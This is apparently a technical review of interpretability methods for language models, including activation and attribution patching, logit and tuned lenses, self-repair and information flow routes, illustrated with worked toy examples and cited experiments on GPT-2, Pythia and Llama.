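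On the indirect-object task, the two methods also picked out different heads. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, where its usual mechanisms break down. After token replacement, the name movers still worked normally with the two names exchanged, but after noise they put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values recovered essentially all of the logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. This is fairly good evidence for their explanation on this task, though they call it tentative. Noise could also make the results very erratic on a task where GPT-2 small completes a range of years.

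The results also depended on which words Zhang and Nanda changed. Patching found at most one of the three name movers when they changed only the second "John", but almost every variant found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary". Different changes to the prompt remove different information, so failing to find a head in one experiment is weak evidence that the head doesn't matter.

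Their other main finding is that probability, used as the metric, can miss components that work against the right answer. With three random names in the contrast prompt, the model gave the original right answer a probability of only 0.0005. A negative name mover can't push this much lower, so its effect didn't show up in the probability, but the logit difference still revealed both negative heads.

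Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement and the logit difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that the logit difference also has a weakness. The model usually favours the wrong answer in the contrast run, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and appear to restore the right answer. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

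When several middle layers of GPT-2 XL were patched together, the joint effect at its peak was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of their separate effects. A high peak may therefore come from layers that matter only in combination.

### One gradient in place of many runs

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, which is impractical when there are many. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each position separately. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, estimates the effect of patching each component using two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

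The estimate follows from treating the model as a straight line near the clean run. Let *S*(*a*) be the score when a component's output is *a* and everything before it is as in the clean run. The gradient ∇*S*(*a*) lists how fast the score changes with each entry of *a*. If *a*′ is the component's output in the contrast run, then a first-order Taylor expansion gives

*S*(*a*′) ≈ *S*(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*) · ∇*S*(*a*)

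Rearranging this gives the estimated effect of the patch:

effect ≈ (*a* − *a*′) · ∇*S*(*a*)

A single backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradient for every component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the formula to a connection between two components by taking the gradient at the receiving component's input.

Like a trace, the backward pass starts from the score, but it uses the slopes of the nonlinear functions instead of freezing the functions. Gradients work well for small changes but can be far off for large ones. In the earlier example, a SiLU neuron receives 3 and −1 from two components. Removing the −1 raises the neuron's output by 1.10, and the gradient predicts a rise of 1.09, compared with 0.88 from the frozen factor. Removing the 3 lowers the output by 2.03, but the gradient predicts a fall of 3.27, which is further off than the frozen estimate of 2.64.

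In the clean run of the four-part network, B is 2 and C stays at zero if B changes slightly, so the gradient does not capture C's backup effect. The score rises by 2 for each unit of A, and A differs by 1 between the runs, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2 for A. It also estimates 2 for B, −1.5 for C and 0 for D. The estimate for B equals its direct effect but is four times its total effect.

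### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues were more concerned about components whose effects attribution patching underestimates than about those it overestimates. Researchers can correct an overestimate by running activation patching on the top-ranked components, but they may never check a component ranked near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues identified two causes of underestimation.

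One source of error is saturation, where a function is nearly flat around the clean input. Attention weights often saturate. If only one key's score varies, the softmax becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off near 0 and 1. Suppose the clean input is 6, which gives an attention weight of 0.998, and patching a query lowers the input to −2. The weight falls to 0.12, but the gradient approximation, which uses the slope at 6, predicts a fall of only 0.02, so the query looks unimportant.

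Their query-key fix recalculates the attention weights that would result from the patched query or key, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

effect of a query ≈ (clean attention weights − patched attention weights) · gradient of the score with respect to those weights

For all the queries and keys in the model, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. An extreme case occurs in the contrast run of the four-part network, where B is 0 and any small rise in B causes an equal fall in C. The gradient-based estimate of B's effect is therefore zero, although replacing B with its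 clean value would raise the score by 0.5.

Kramár and colleagues introduced GradDrop to deal with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates and rescales the average, because each component's own layer is blocked in one of the passes. In the four-part network, blocking C removes the cancellation and gives B an estimate of 2 on that pass, so B's score is no longer zero.

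AtP\* combines both repairs. In tests on Pythia, a family of openly available models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching already beat every alternative tried, such as patching random groups of components. The repairs improved it further. On a prompt about cities and countries, most of the gain for attention came from the query-key fix. GradDrop raised the ranking of a few neurons that the ordinary method had placed much too low. The evidence that cancellation caused those low rankings is mixed: two of the three worst cases had direct effects more than five times their total effects, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

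AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random subsets of the low-ranked components and use the results to set a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them. They tested only a few prompt pairs, many of which they chose because they had clear answers, though a pair of random texts gave only somewhat worse results.

### Gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues dealt with flat gradients differently. Their method, EAP-IG, adapts integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. A function that is flat at the clean prompt but has a different value at the contrast prompt must slope somewhere in between, and the average includes that slope.

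In the four-part network, as the input moves from 0 to 1, C cancels every change in B until the input reaches 0.75. The slope of the score is therefore 0 for the first three quarters of the way and 2 for the last quarter, an average of 0.5. A differs by 1 between the runs, so its estimated effect is 0.5, the same as its true effect. An estimate this accurate requires many blends. With the five evenly spaced blends that Hanna and colleagues use, two fall in the last quarter, and the estimate is 0.8.

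| Part | Patching | Direct effect | Gradient in clean run | Gradient in contrast run | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching and integrated gradients agree here partly because the network is simple. EAP-IG gradually changes the whole input, so other components change along with the one of interest, whereas patching changes only that component and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. In a real model, the two can differ no matter how many blends EAP-IG uses.

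On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those from activation patching, and EAP's correlation was lower on every task. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and it ranked the full set of connections less accurately than EAP did. It agreed more closely with patching on roughly the 50 most important connections, where accuracy matters most for finding a circuit, and its circuits were often more faithful than EAP's.

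*Beyond Patching* (2026) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still describe EAP-IG as the remedy for flat gradients, but the problem remains open. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) actually patches a few components, learns how the gradient estimates tend to err, and adjusts the estimates for the other components. It also warns that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit when many change together. In the four-part network, B and C have separate effects of 0.5 and −1.5, which add up to −1, but setting both to their contrast values at once has an effect of 0.5, the same as changing B alone.

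## Direct contribution: what each part writes to the answer, and when this differs from its effect

Activation patching gives part B of the four-part network an effect of 0.5, but B directly contributes 2 of the 3 points in the clean score. Direct logit attribution measures this direct contribution. The logit is a sum with one term for each component, so the method can read each term from a single run, without a contrast prompt.

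### From the sum to a score for each component

Without normalisation, a component's term is the dot product of its output with the answer's unembedding column. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, work out what changes when the model applies RMSNorm first. RMSNorm divides the final vector *r* by σ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If we fold the gain into the unembedding column, then

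logit(Mary) = *r* · *u*(Mary) / σ = Σ*c* (output of *c*) · *u*(Mary) / σ

If we freeze σ at its value in this run, each term depends on one component only:

direct attribution of *c* = (output of *c*) · *u*(Mary) / σ

To account for LayerNorm, we also subtract from each component's output the mean of its entries, and count the learned shift as a constant term. To explain the logit difference, we use *u*(Mary) − *u*(John) in place of *u*(Mary). McGrath and colleagues instead explain a single token's logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary, so they don't have to choose a wrong answer to compare against.

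This small example uses a residual stream with three entries and leaves out the gain. The column for "Mary" is (3, 0, 1) and the column for "John" is (0, 3, 1), so the first minus the second is (3, −3, 0). The final vector is (5, 1, −1). Its squared entries average 9, so σ is 3.

| Component | Output | Dot product with (3, −3, 0) | Direct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 1) | −3 | −1 |
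| Attention head | (6, 0, 0) | 18 | 6 |
| MLP layer | (−1, 0, −2) | −3 | −1 |
| Sum | (5, 1, −1) | 12 | 4 |

We can check the total by computing the two logits from the final vector. "Mary" gets 14/3 and "John" gets 2/3, a difference of 4. The MLP layer's largest entry, −2, does not affect this difference because both columns have a 1 in that place, so it lowers both logits equally.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

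The logit lens applies the same projection to the residual stream partway through the network. At that point, the stream holds everything the components have written so far. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, introduced the method on a 48-layer version of GPT-2.

In the example above, the lens gives a logit difference of −3.7 after the embedding, 4.2 after the head and 4 after the MLP layer. The running totals of the direct attributions are −1, 5 and 4. The two sets of values differ until the last stage because the lens divides by the root mean square of the stream at each stage, whereas direct attribution always divides by its final value.

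The readings often look like successive guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens gives "oreceptor" at some of GPT-2's layers and "oregressive" at later ones. The post describes the early guesses as mostly wrong but often sensible, with the right part of speech or tone, and the later layers as refining them.

A sequence of guesses doesn't explain what caused them. In the clean run of the four-part network, the lens gives a score of 0 after A, 2 after B, 2 after C and 3 after D. This shows that the score rose at B, but not that B was doubling something A had written. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, the prompt uses the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". At the last position, "plasma" becomes the lens's guess only in the last few layers. Yet the first "plasma" remained unusually prominent through the layers at its own position, so the information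 was in the network long before it showed up in the lens at the last position.

The lens also assumes that every layer represents words in the form the unembedding is trained to decode. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this assumption fails in several models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave some words systematically more probability than the model's final output did, a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by only 0.0068 bits.

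One reason is that the lens replaces everything the later layers would add with zero, when their average contribution may be far from zero. Another is that the directions standing for a given feature drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both by training a matrix *A* and a vector *b* for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = logit lens(*Ah* + *b*)

where *h* is the stream after that layer. Training adjusts *A* and *b* until the lens's distribution over tokens is as close as possible to the model's final one. The resulting lens has much less bias, and it predicts text better than the logit lens at every layer tested.

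A lens trained to predict the final output might rely on information the model never uses. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the stream that most influenced the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then erased each one from the model. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and none mattered to the lens alone. This is good evidence that the tuned lens reads information the model later uses. However, the lens doesn't identify which components wrote that information, and an accurate prediction at layer 18 may only mean that a matrix can extract in one step what the model takes several more layers to compute.

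### IG-Lens

Direct attributions add up to a logit, but people usually want to know about a probability. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, divides the probability of a token among layers. Let *p*(*h*) be the probability that the logit lens gives the token when the stream is *h*. Choose some layers, and let *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be the stream after each, with *h*₀ as a baseline, for which Nguyen uses the average over all positions in the text. The attribution of the *j*-th chosen layer is the integral of the gradient of *p* along the straight line from *h*ⱼ₋₁ to *h*ⱼ. The integral of a gradient along a path equals the change between its ends, so

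attribution of layer *j* = *p*(*h*ⱼ) − *p*(*h*ⱼ₋₁)

When we add these up, each intermediate probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only *p*(final) − *p*(baseline) remains. This total is exact without freezing the normalisation or the softmax.

The formula also shows that each attribution is the difference between two successive logit lens readings. Nguyen acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and presents the exact division of a probability as the paper's contribution. Because the method relies on these readings, it must inherit the lens's faults, including its bias in models such as GPT-Neo. The credit also depends on the order of the layers. Suppose two layers each add 2 to the logit difference between the only two possible tokens, starting from zero. The probability rises from 50% to 88% and then to 98%, so the earlier layer gets 38 percentage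 points and the later one gets 10, even though both add the same amount to the logit difference.

In Nguyen's example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, answers "What is the capital of Vietnam?" For the word "capital" in the answer, 0.96 of the probability has appeared by layer 12. "Hanoi" takes two tokens, and for the second, 0.59 of the probability appears only in the final layer, 16. These figures depend on which layers one chooses, because each chosen layer's figure includes everything added since the previous chosen layer.

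Nguyen confirmed that the terms add up as the proof requires, but proposed and did not run a test of whether the layer the method credits is also the one where ablation lowers the probability most. There is reason to doubt that the two match, because the method leaves out any effect a layer has through later attention heads and MLP layers. Nguyen advises against using it to measure a layer's total effect.

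### Why B scores 2 here and 0.5 under patching

In the clean run, direct attribution assigns the four parts contributions of 0, 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the score of 3. The following table lists these numbers next to the effects of replacing each part's output.

| Part | Direct attribution | Direct effect of contrast value | Total effect of contrast value | Total effect of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
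| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

McGrath and colleagues show how the first two columns are related. With the normalisation frozen, the direct effect of swapping in another output is the component's attribution in the clean run minus the attribution of the new output. For C, this is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, so nothing is subtracted and the direct effect equals the direct logit attribution. This is why direct logit attribution includes D's constant output, while patching from a similar prompt does not.

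The remaining disagreement is the indirect effect through later components, which is −1.5 for B and 0.5 for A.

The two numbers for B measure different things, so neither corrects the other. B wrote 2 points of the actual score, but the score would have been only 0.5 lower if B had written its contrast value and C had responded. We need the 2 to explain where the 3 points came from and the 0.5 to predict how much disabling B would lower the score.

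Researchers choose between patching and direct attribution according to the question, or combine them. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) proposes using patching to find the circuit for a task, and then direct attribution to find which parts of the circuit push towards the wrong answer on prompts designed to mislead the model. A part with a large negative attribution may be contributing to the error.

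*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts in which some of the worked examples are wrong, and argues that patching would measure the wrong thing there. Some heads register the conflict and others resolve it. Patching clean outputs into the heads that register the conflict removes it, so those heads appear to have resolved it. Direct attribution leaves the conflict in place and measures what each head writes in response.

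Direct attribution is worse than patching at finding a whole circuit. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compares the methods on transformers that produce mathematical formulas. Direct attribution consistently selected larger circuits than patching did, and the paper calls its own cut-off for including a component arbitrary.

### Components that write for other components

In the Chinchilla-family model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating early layers had large total effects, although those layers had almost no direct effect. Like part A, these layers matter mainly because later components read what they write.

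For many components, the direct contribution must differ from the effect because of the token position at which they write. The logits for the next word are computed from the residual stream at the last token, so anything a component writes at an earlier token can affect them only through an attention head. In GPT-2 small, for example, the duplicate token heads write at the second "John", while the answer is predicted at "to". What they write at "John" therefore has a direct attribution of exactly zero, and a method that measures only direct contributions misses it.

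*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that direct attribution also becomes less reliable with distance from the unembedding, and that this has biased the search for backups. Previous studies used direct attribution to find which components responded to an ablation, and every backup they found was in a late layer. This may be partly because the method detects late backups more easily, so the failure to find early ones is weak evidence that none exist.

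### Later layers that compensate

McGrath and colleagues expected that removing a layer would lower the logit of the model's top token by at least the layer's direct attribution, because removal should also disrupt later layers. To test this, they gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each prompt, they computed every layer's direct attribution to the top token. They then replaced one layer's output at the last position with its outputs from 15 other prompts and computed all the attributions again.

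"The Hydra Effect" found that, for most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it. In its examples, attention layer 20 contributed more after another attention layer was ablated. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. Late MLP layers, which often lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less once the attention layer that had been raising it was removed.

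McGrath and colleagues measured the response by adding up the changes in the direct contributions of all later layers. The more an attention layer had contributed, the more the later layers compensated for its loss. This relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of the response there came from the MLP layers. In the middle of the network, where the effects were strongest, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

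The developers trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be a general explanation for backup behavior. It may still have encouraged the backup heads in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues suggested it produced them. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor networks that can do without them.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore removed single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

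self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct attribution

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly to the logit, but replacing its output with the one it produces on an unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2. The replacement lowers the head's direct contribution by about 0.5, so the self-repair is about −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. For B in the four-part network, the self-repair is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, which equals what C writes.

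Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. On average it was incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, so the right token's logit rose when they removed a helpful head. For some heads with a substantial direct attribution, that attribution was almost no help in predicting the effect of removing the head. Because self-repair varies so much, no single percentage converts a head's direct attribution into the effect of removing it.

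Some of this repair involves no backup component at all, because removing a head usually shrinks the denominator of the last normalisation. For a head with no layers after it, if *S* is the denominator before removal and *S*′ the one after,

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in attribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and the ratio *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, removing the head leaves 14.5, which the 2% change in scale raises to 14.79. The logit therefore falls by only 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution.

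Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output from another text reduced the normalisation denominator on 91% of these tokens, and setting the output to zero reduced it on all of them. Across many layers and models, the resulting rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct attribution. They had to cap extreme values to get a usable average, and they regard the figure as a rough indication. They suggest freezing the normalisation during ablation, or avoiding zero ablation, to keep this effect out of the measurement.

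The rest came from later heads and neurons. In Llama 7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer often made up for 10% or more of what one head had contributed. Many of these neurons had been lowering the right token's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation. The neurons differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron was in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

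Rushing and Nanda speculate that self-repair happens because many layers of a transformer each reduce the error in a running guess. On this view, removing one head leaves an error that the next capable head will reduce. To support this, they fed the backup name movers in GPT-2 small the residual stream that the ordinary name movers normally read, and the backups began copying the name. However, previous token heads and induction heads did not seem to have backups, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

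Newer experiments suggest that a head's repair can vary, and that repair is more complicated than the four-part network makes it look. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew steadily and then changed abruptly during further training on the indirect-object task. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds repair in Pythia, OPT and Llama models after removing heads that retrieve information from the prompt. The backup heads contributed more when the retrieval heads were removed entirely, but barely responded when only the direct input from those heads was removed. In the four-part network, part C responds directly to B, whereas these backup heads seem to respond to wider changes in the model.

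### Signals that later layers erase

Self-repair begins when someone removes a component, whereas erasure happens in the normal run, when a later component cancels what an earlier one wrote. McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show how easily the two can look alike. A component writes *x*, which normally equals the input *u*, and the output is *x* + *f*. Under erasure, *f* is −*x*, so the output is always 0. Under self-repair, *f* is 0 when *x* has its normal value, and *f* is *u* otherwise, so the output is always *u*.

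Setting *x* to 0 doesn't change the answer in either case, so patching gives the component an effect of zero, while direct attribution gives it *u*. Only the attribution of *f* in the normal run distinguishes the two cases, since it is −*u* under erasure and 0 under self-repair. The attributions add up correctly in both cases, so a method can satisfy conservation and still credit a component for a signal that never reached the answer.

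Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found erasure in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. To track how much of a component's output *b* remained in the residual stream *a*, they calculated

projection ratio = *a* · *b* / |*b*|²

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. For head 0.2 in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads, when it dropped close to 0. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the head's output in the typical case.

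Janiak and colleagues tested whether these six heads were responding to head 0.2 by subtracting its output from what the six heads copy, leaving the rest of their input unchanged. The ratio after that layer was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depended on the six heads reading head 0.2's output.

The direct attributions showed the same cancellation. Over 30 texts, Janiak and colleagues measured how much head 0.2 contributed to the logit difference between the model's top two tokens, and how much the six heads contributed by erasing head 0.2's output. The two contributions were strongly negatively correlated (−0.70), and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's contribution on average. A method that traces the score further back would pass this negative contribution on to head 0.2, reducing its credit.

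They also built four prompts on which head 0.2 appeared to help with the answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". Direct attribution credited the head with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its credit hardly changed, so it wasn't using anything about cupboards. The credit of the other leading heads changed a great deal in the same test.

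Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head made no direct contribution to these answers. The replacement test alone doesn't establish this, because part D also writes the same amount on every prompt, and the point it adds is a real part of the score. Crediting the head is misleading because its output is constant and there is evidence that later heads cancel much of it. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, where a constant preference for one word should cancel out, and checking the results with activation patching.

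GELU-4L is very small, and the study examined only one head. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in much larger models. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average was about −0.2. For two equally long vectors, a similarity of −0.2 means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Vectors from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

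The opposition seems to be a response to the earlier layer. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled up one layer's contribution before the next layer read it, the next layer opposed it more strongly, roughly in proportion. The next layer reversed the contribution almost completely along some directions and increased it by about half along others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they have not tested this.

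Patrawala and colleagues measured whole vectors rather than their projections onto an answer, so their results don't show how much of a typical direct attribution is later canceled. But the opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which is a reason to distrust large attributions there. They did not find this opposition in GPT-2, so the results that made direct attribution look dependable on GPT-2 small may not carry over to newer models.

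## Passing the answer's score backwards layer by layer

Direct logit attribution shows that the name mover heads in GPT-2 small raised the score of "Mary", but not where they got the name. A backward trace divides what each head wrote among the vectors that head read, then repeats this layer by layer back to the prompt. Methods differ mainly in what they divide. Some divide the vectors in the residual stream without regard to any particular answer, while others divide the answer's logit and track which contributions raised or lowered it.

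### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) divides vectors into the parts that were added to make them. It represents the model's run on a prompt as a graph. Each node is the residual stream at one token position, just after an attention layer or an MLP layer. Each edge is a vector the model added to form that node. A node after an MLP layer has two incoming edges, one for the MLP's output and one for the stream the layer received. A node after an attention layer has an edge for the stream the layer received, plus edges for what the heads added from its own position and earlier ones.

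A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so it splits into one term for each position the head read:

term from position *j* = *aᵢⱼ* · *xⱼ* · L · W_OV

Here *xⱼ* is the residual vector before normalisation, and L is a matrix that applies LayerNorm with its standard deviation frozen. The attention weight *aᵢⱼ* is frozen too. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens and each attention layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so each layer adds 12 × 14 = 168 such terms to the residual stream at the last position.

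The method then has to decide how much each term matters. If a node *y* is the sum of several vectors, and *z* is one of them, then

proximity(*z*) = max(‖*y*‖ − ‖*z* − *y*‖, 0)

importance(*z*) = proximity(*z*) / sum of all the proximities

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The closer a vector is to the total, the larger its share. Suppose (5, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 0) add up to (4, 2), which has length 6. Their distances from the total are 3, 4 and 7, so their proximities are 3, 2 and 0, and their importances are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The last vector cancelled part of the first, but it gets the same importance as a vector that wrote nothing.

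The trace starts from the final residual vector at the last position. It keeps the incoming edges whose importance is above a threshold, moves to the nodes at their other ends, and repeats this until it reaches the embeddings. Ferrando and Voita set the threshold at 0.03 or 0.04 for GPT-2 small. At 0.03, an edge has to supply more than 3% of the node it enters, rather than 3% of the answer. A route of three edges that each supply 10% of the node they enter would therefore stay in the graph, even though it carries only about a thousandth of the final vector.

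None of this uses the unembedding, so the routes at a given position are the same for "Mary", "John" and every other token in the vocabulary. They show what went into the vector from which the model computed its answer, but a head can lie on a route without making "Mary" more likely.

### The heads that patching leaves out

Ferrando and Voita compared their routes with the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by patching. They traced the indirect-object prompts, as well as contrast prompts that contained three different names, and counted how often each head in GPT-2 small had at least one term on the routes. The routes consisted largely of heads from the patching circuit. Several heads that patching had not found appeared on nearly every prompt. These generic heads were just as frequent on the contrast prompts, so they disappeared from the difference between the two sets. Patching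 would miss them for the same reason it misses the constant part D of the four-part network.

The previous token heads were also active about equally often on both sets of prompts, so Ferrando and Voita conclude that these heads are not specific to the task. This doesn't quite contradict Wang and colleagues, because a head can do the same job on both sets and still supply the fact that decides the answer on one of them. Counting how often a head is active can't show whether it supplies that fact.

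The same issue arises in their other comparison, on the greater-than task. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found a circuit for this task by patching, with contrast prompts whose first year ended in 01. When Ferrando and Voita traced such contrast prompts, every head that mattered for the original prompts also mattered for these. When they changed the first year's ending to 00, the heads that handle the comparison became less important. Their explanation is that a year ending in 01 still requires a comparison, because 00 would be a wrong continuation.

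Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a contrast that a person has to choose. Zhang and Nanda did find this dependence when they changed different names in the prompt. But Ferrando and Voita's experiment is weak evidence for it, since the numbers that changed between 01 and 00 came from flow routes, not patching.

Another possible reply is that the contrast determines which question patching answers. With 01 as the contrast, patching identifies the heads that carry the information that the year was 32 rather than 01. A head that passes on the year is active in both runs but writes something different in each, so swapping its output changes the answer. With 00 as the contrast, patching comes closer to identifying the heads the model needs to compare years at all. These are different questions, so the difference in results is not a fault in the method,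 but a patching result is incomplete unless the contrast is reported with it.

In some cases no suitable contrast exists. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, compared how models form the past tense in English and in Chinese, where the verb has the same form in the present and the past. They could not build matching pairs of prompts, so they used flow routes alongside path patching. They found that flow routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components. In BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, head frequencies on the English and Chinese versions of the indirect-object task had a correlation of 0.72, but the correlation between the English version and the unrelated past-tense task was still 0.48. This suggests that much of any list of routes consists of heads that are active on almost any text.

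Those heads are interesting in themselves but very hard to study with patching. Ferrando and Voita traced 1,000 ordinary sentences through Llama 2 7B and found that almost all previous token heads were by far the most important heads in their layers. Other important heads join the pieces of words split into several tokens. Some of the heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on ordinary text. The method also needs no interventions, so self-repair can't distort its results, and Ferrando and Voita estimate that it is about 100 times faster than patching.

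### Dividing a logit among the words of a prompt

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, a method that starts from the logit. The method computes the direct attribution of every MLP layer and attention layer at the last position, then splits each attention layer's attribution among the positions its heads read. Each term is a signed contribution to the logit.

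By the middle of the network, however, the stream at the position of one word holds information from many other words. ALTI-Logit therefore estimates what proportion of each vector came from each word of the prompt. It computes these proportions one layer at a time with the proximity formula, and multiplies the resulting matrices together to follow the mixing back to the embeddings. In the paper's example, the vectors at two positions contribute 10 and 4 points to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the vector that contributed 10 and a quarter of the other, so it receives

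10 · ½ + 4 · ¼ = 6

We can explain a logit difference by subtracting the scores for the wrong answer from those for the right one. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small's logit for "has" is 3.1 higher than its logit for "have", and ALTI-Logit traces this difference mainly to "report", the word the verb should agree with. Across several grammatical tasks, ALTI-Logit's scores matched the grammatically relevant words better than scores from gradients or from deleting words. This is encouraging, but treating it as evidence for the method assumes that the model uses the same words a grammarian would. The model's mistakes provide better evidence, because when GPT-2 XL gave the ungrammatical word a higher logit, the relevant words had usually contributed less to the logit difference.

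ALTI-Logit can credit the wrong word, because its amounts concern a particular answer and its proportions do not. Suppose the vector at some position is (8, 2), one word supplied (8, 0) and another supplied (0, 2), and a head reads only the second entry. Everything the head wrote to the answer came from the second word, but the proximity formula gives that word 20% of the credit and the other word 80%. The credits still add up. ALTI-Logit also does not trace the MLP outputs at the last position any further back. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, write its total as the contributions of those outputs plus those of the input tokens.

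Logit flow, from Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, traces neurons instead of words. Besides MLP neurons, it counts each entry of a head's value vector at each position as an "attention neuron". The score of a neuron with output *v* is the amount by which it raises the log probability of the answer *s*, according to the logit lens:

score = log *p*(*s* | *h* + *v*) − log *p*(*s* | *h*)

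where *h* is the stream entering the neuron's layer. Early neurons rarely affect the answer directly, so Yu and colleagues score an early MLP neuron by how strongly its output activates the 300 highest-scoring attention neurons, and weight each of these activations by the attention neuron's own score. The trace thus goes back only one step beyond the direct contributions. Its scores need not add up to anything, because it tests each neuron separately in a nonlinear function.

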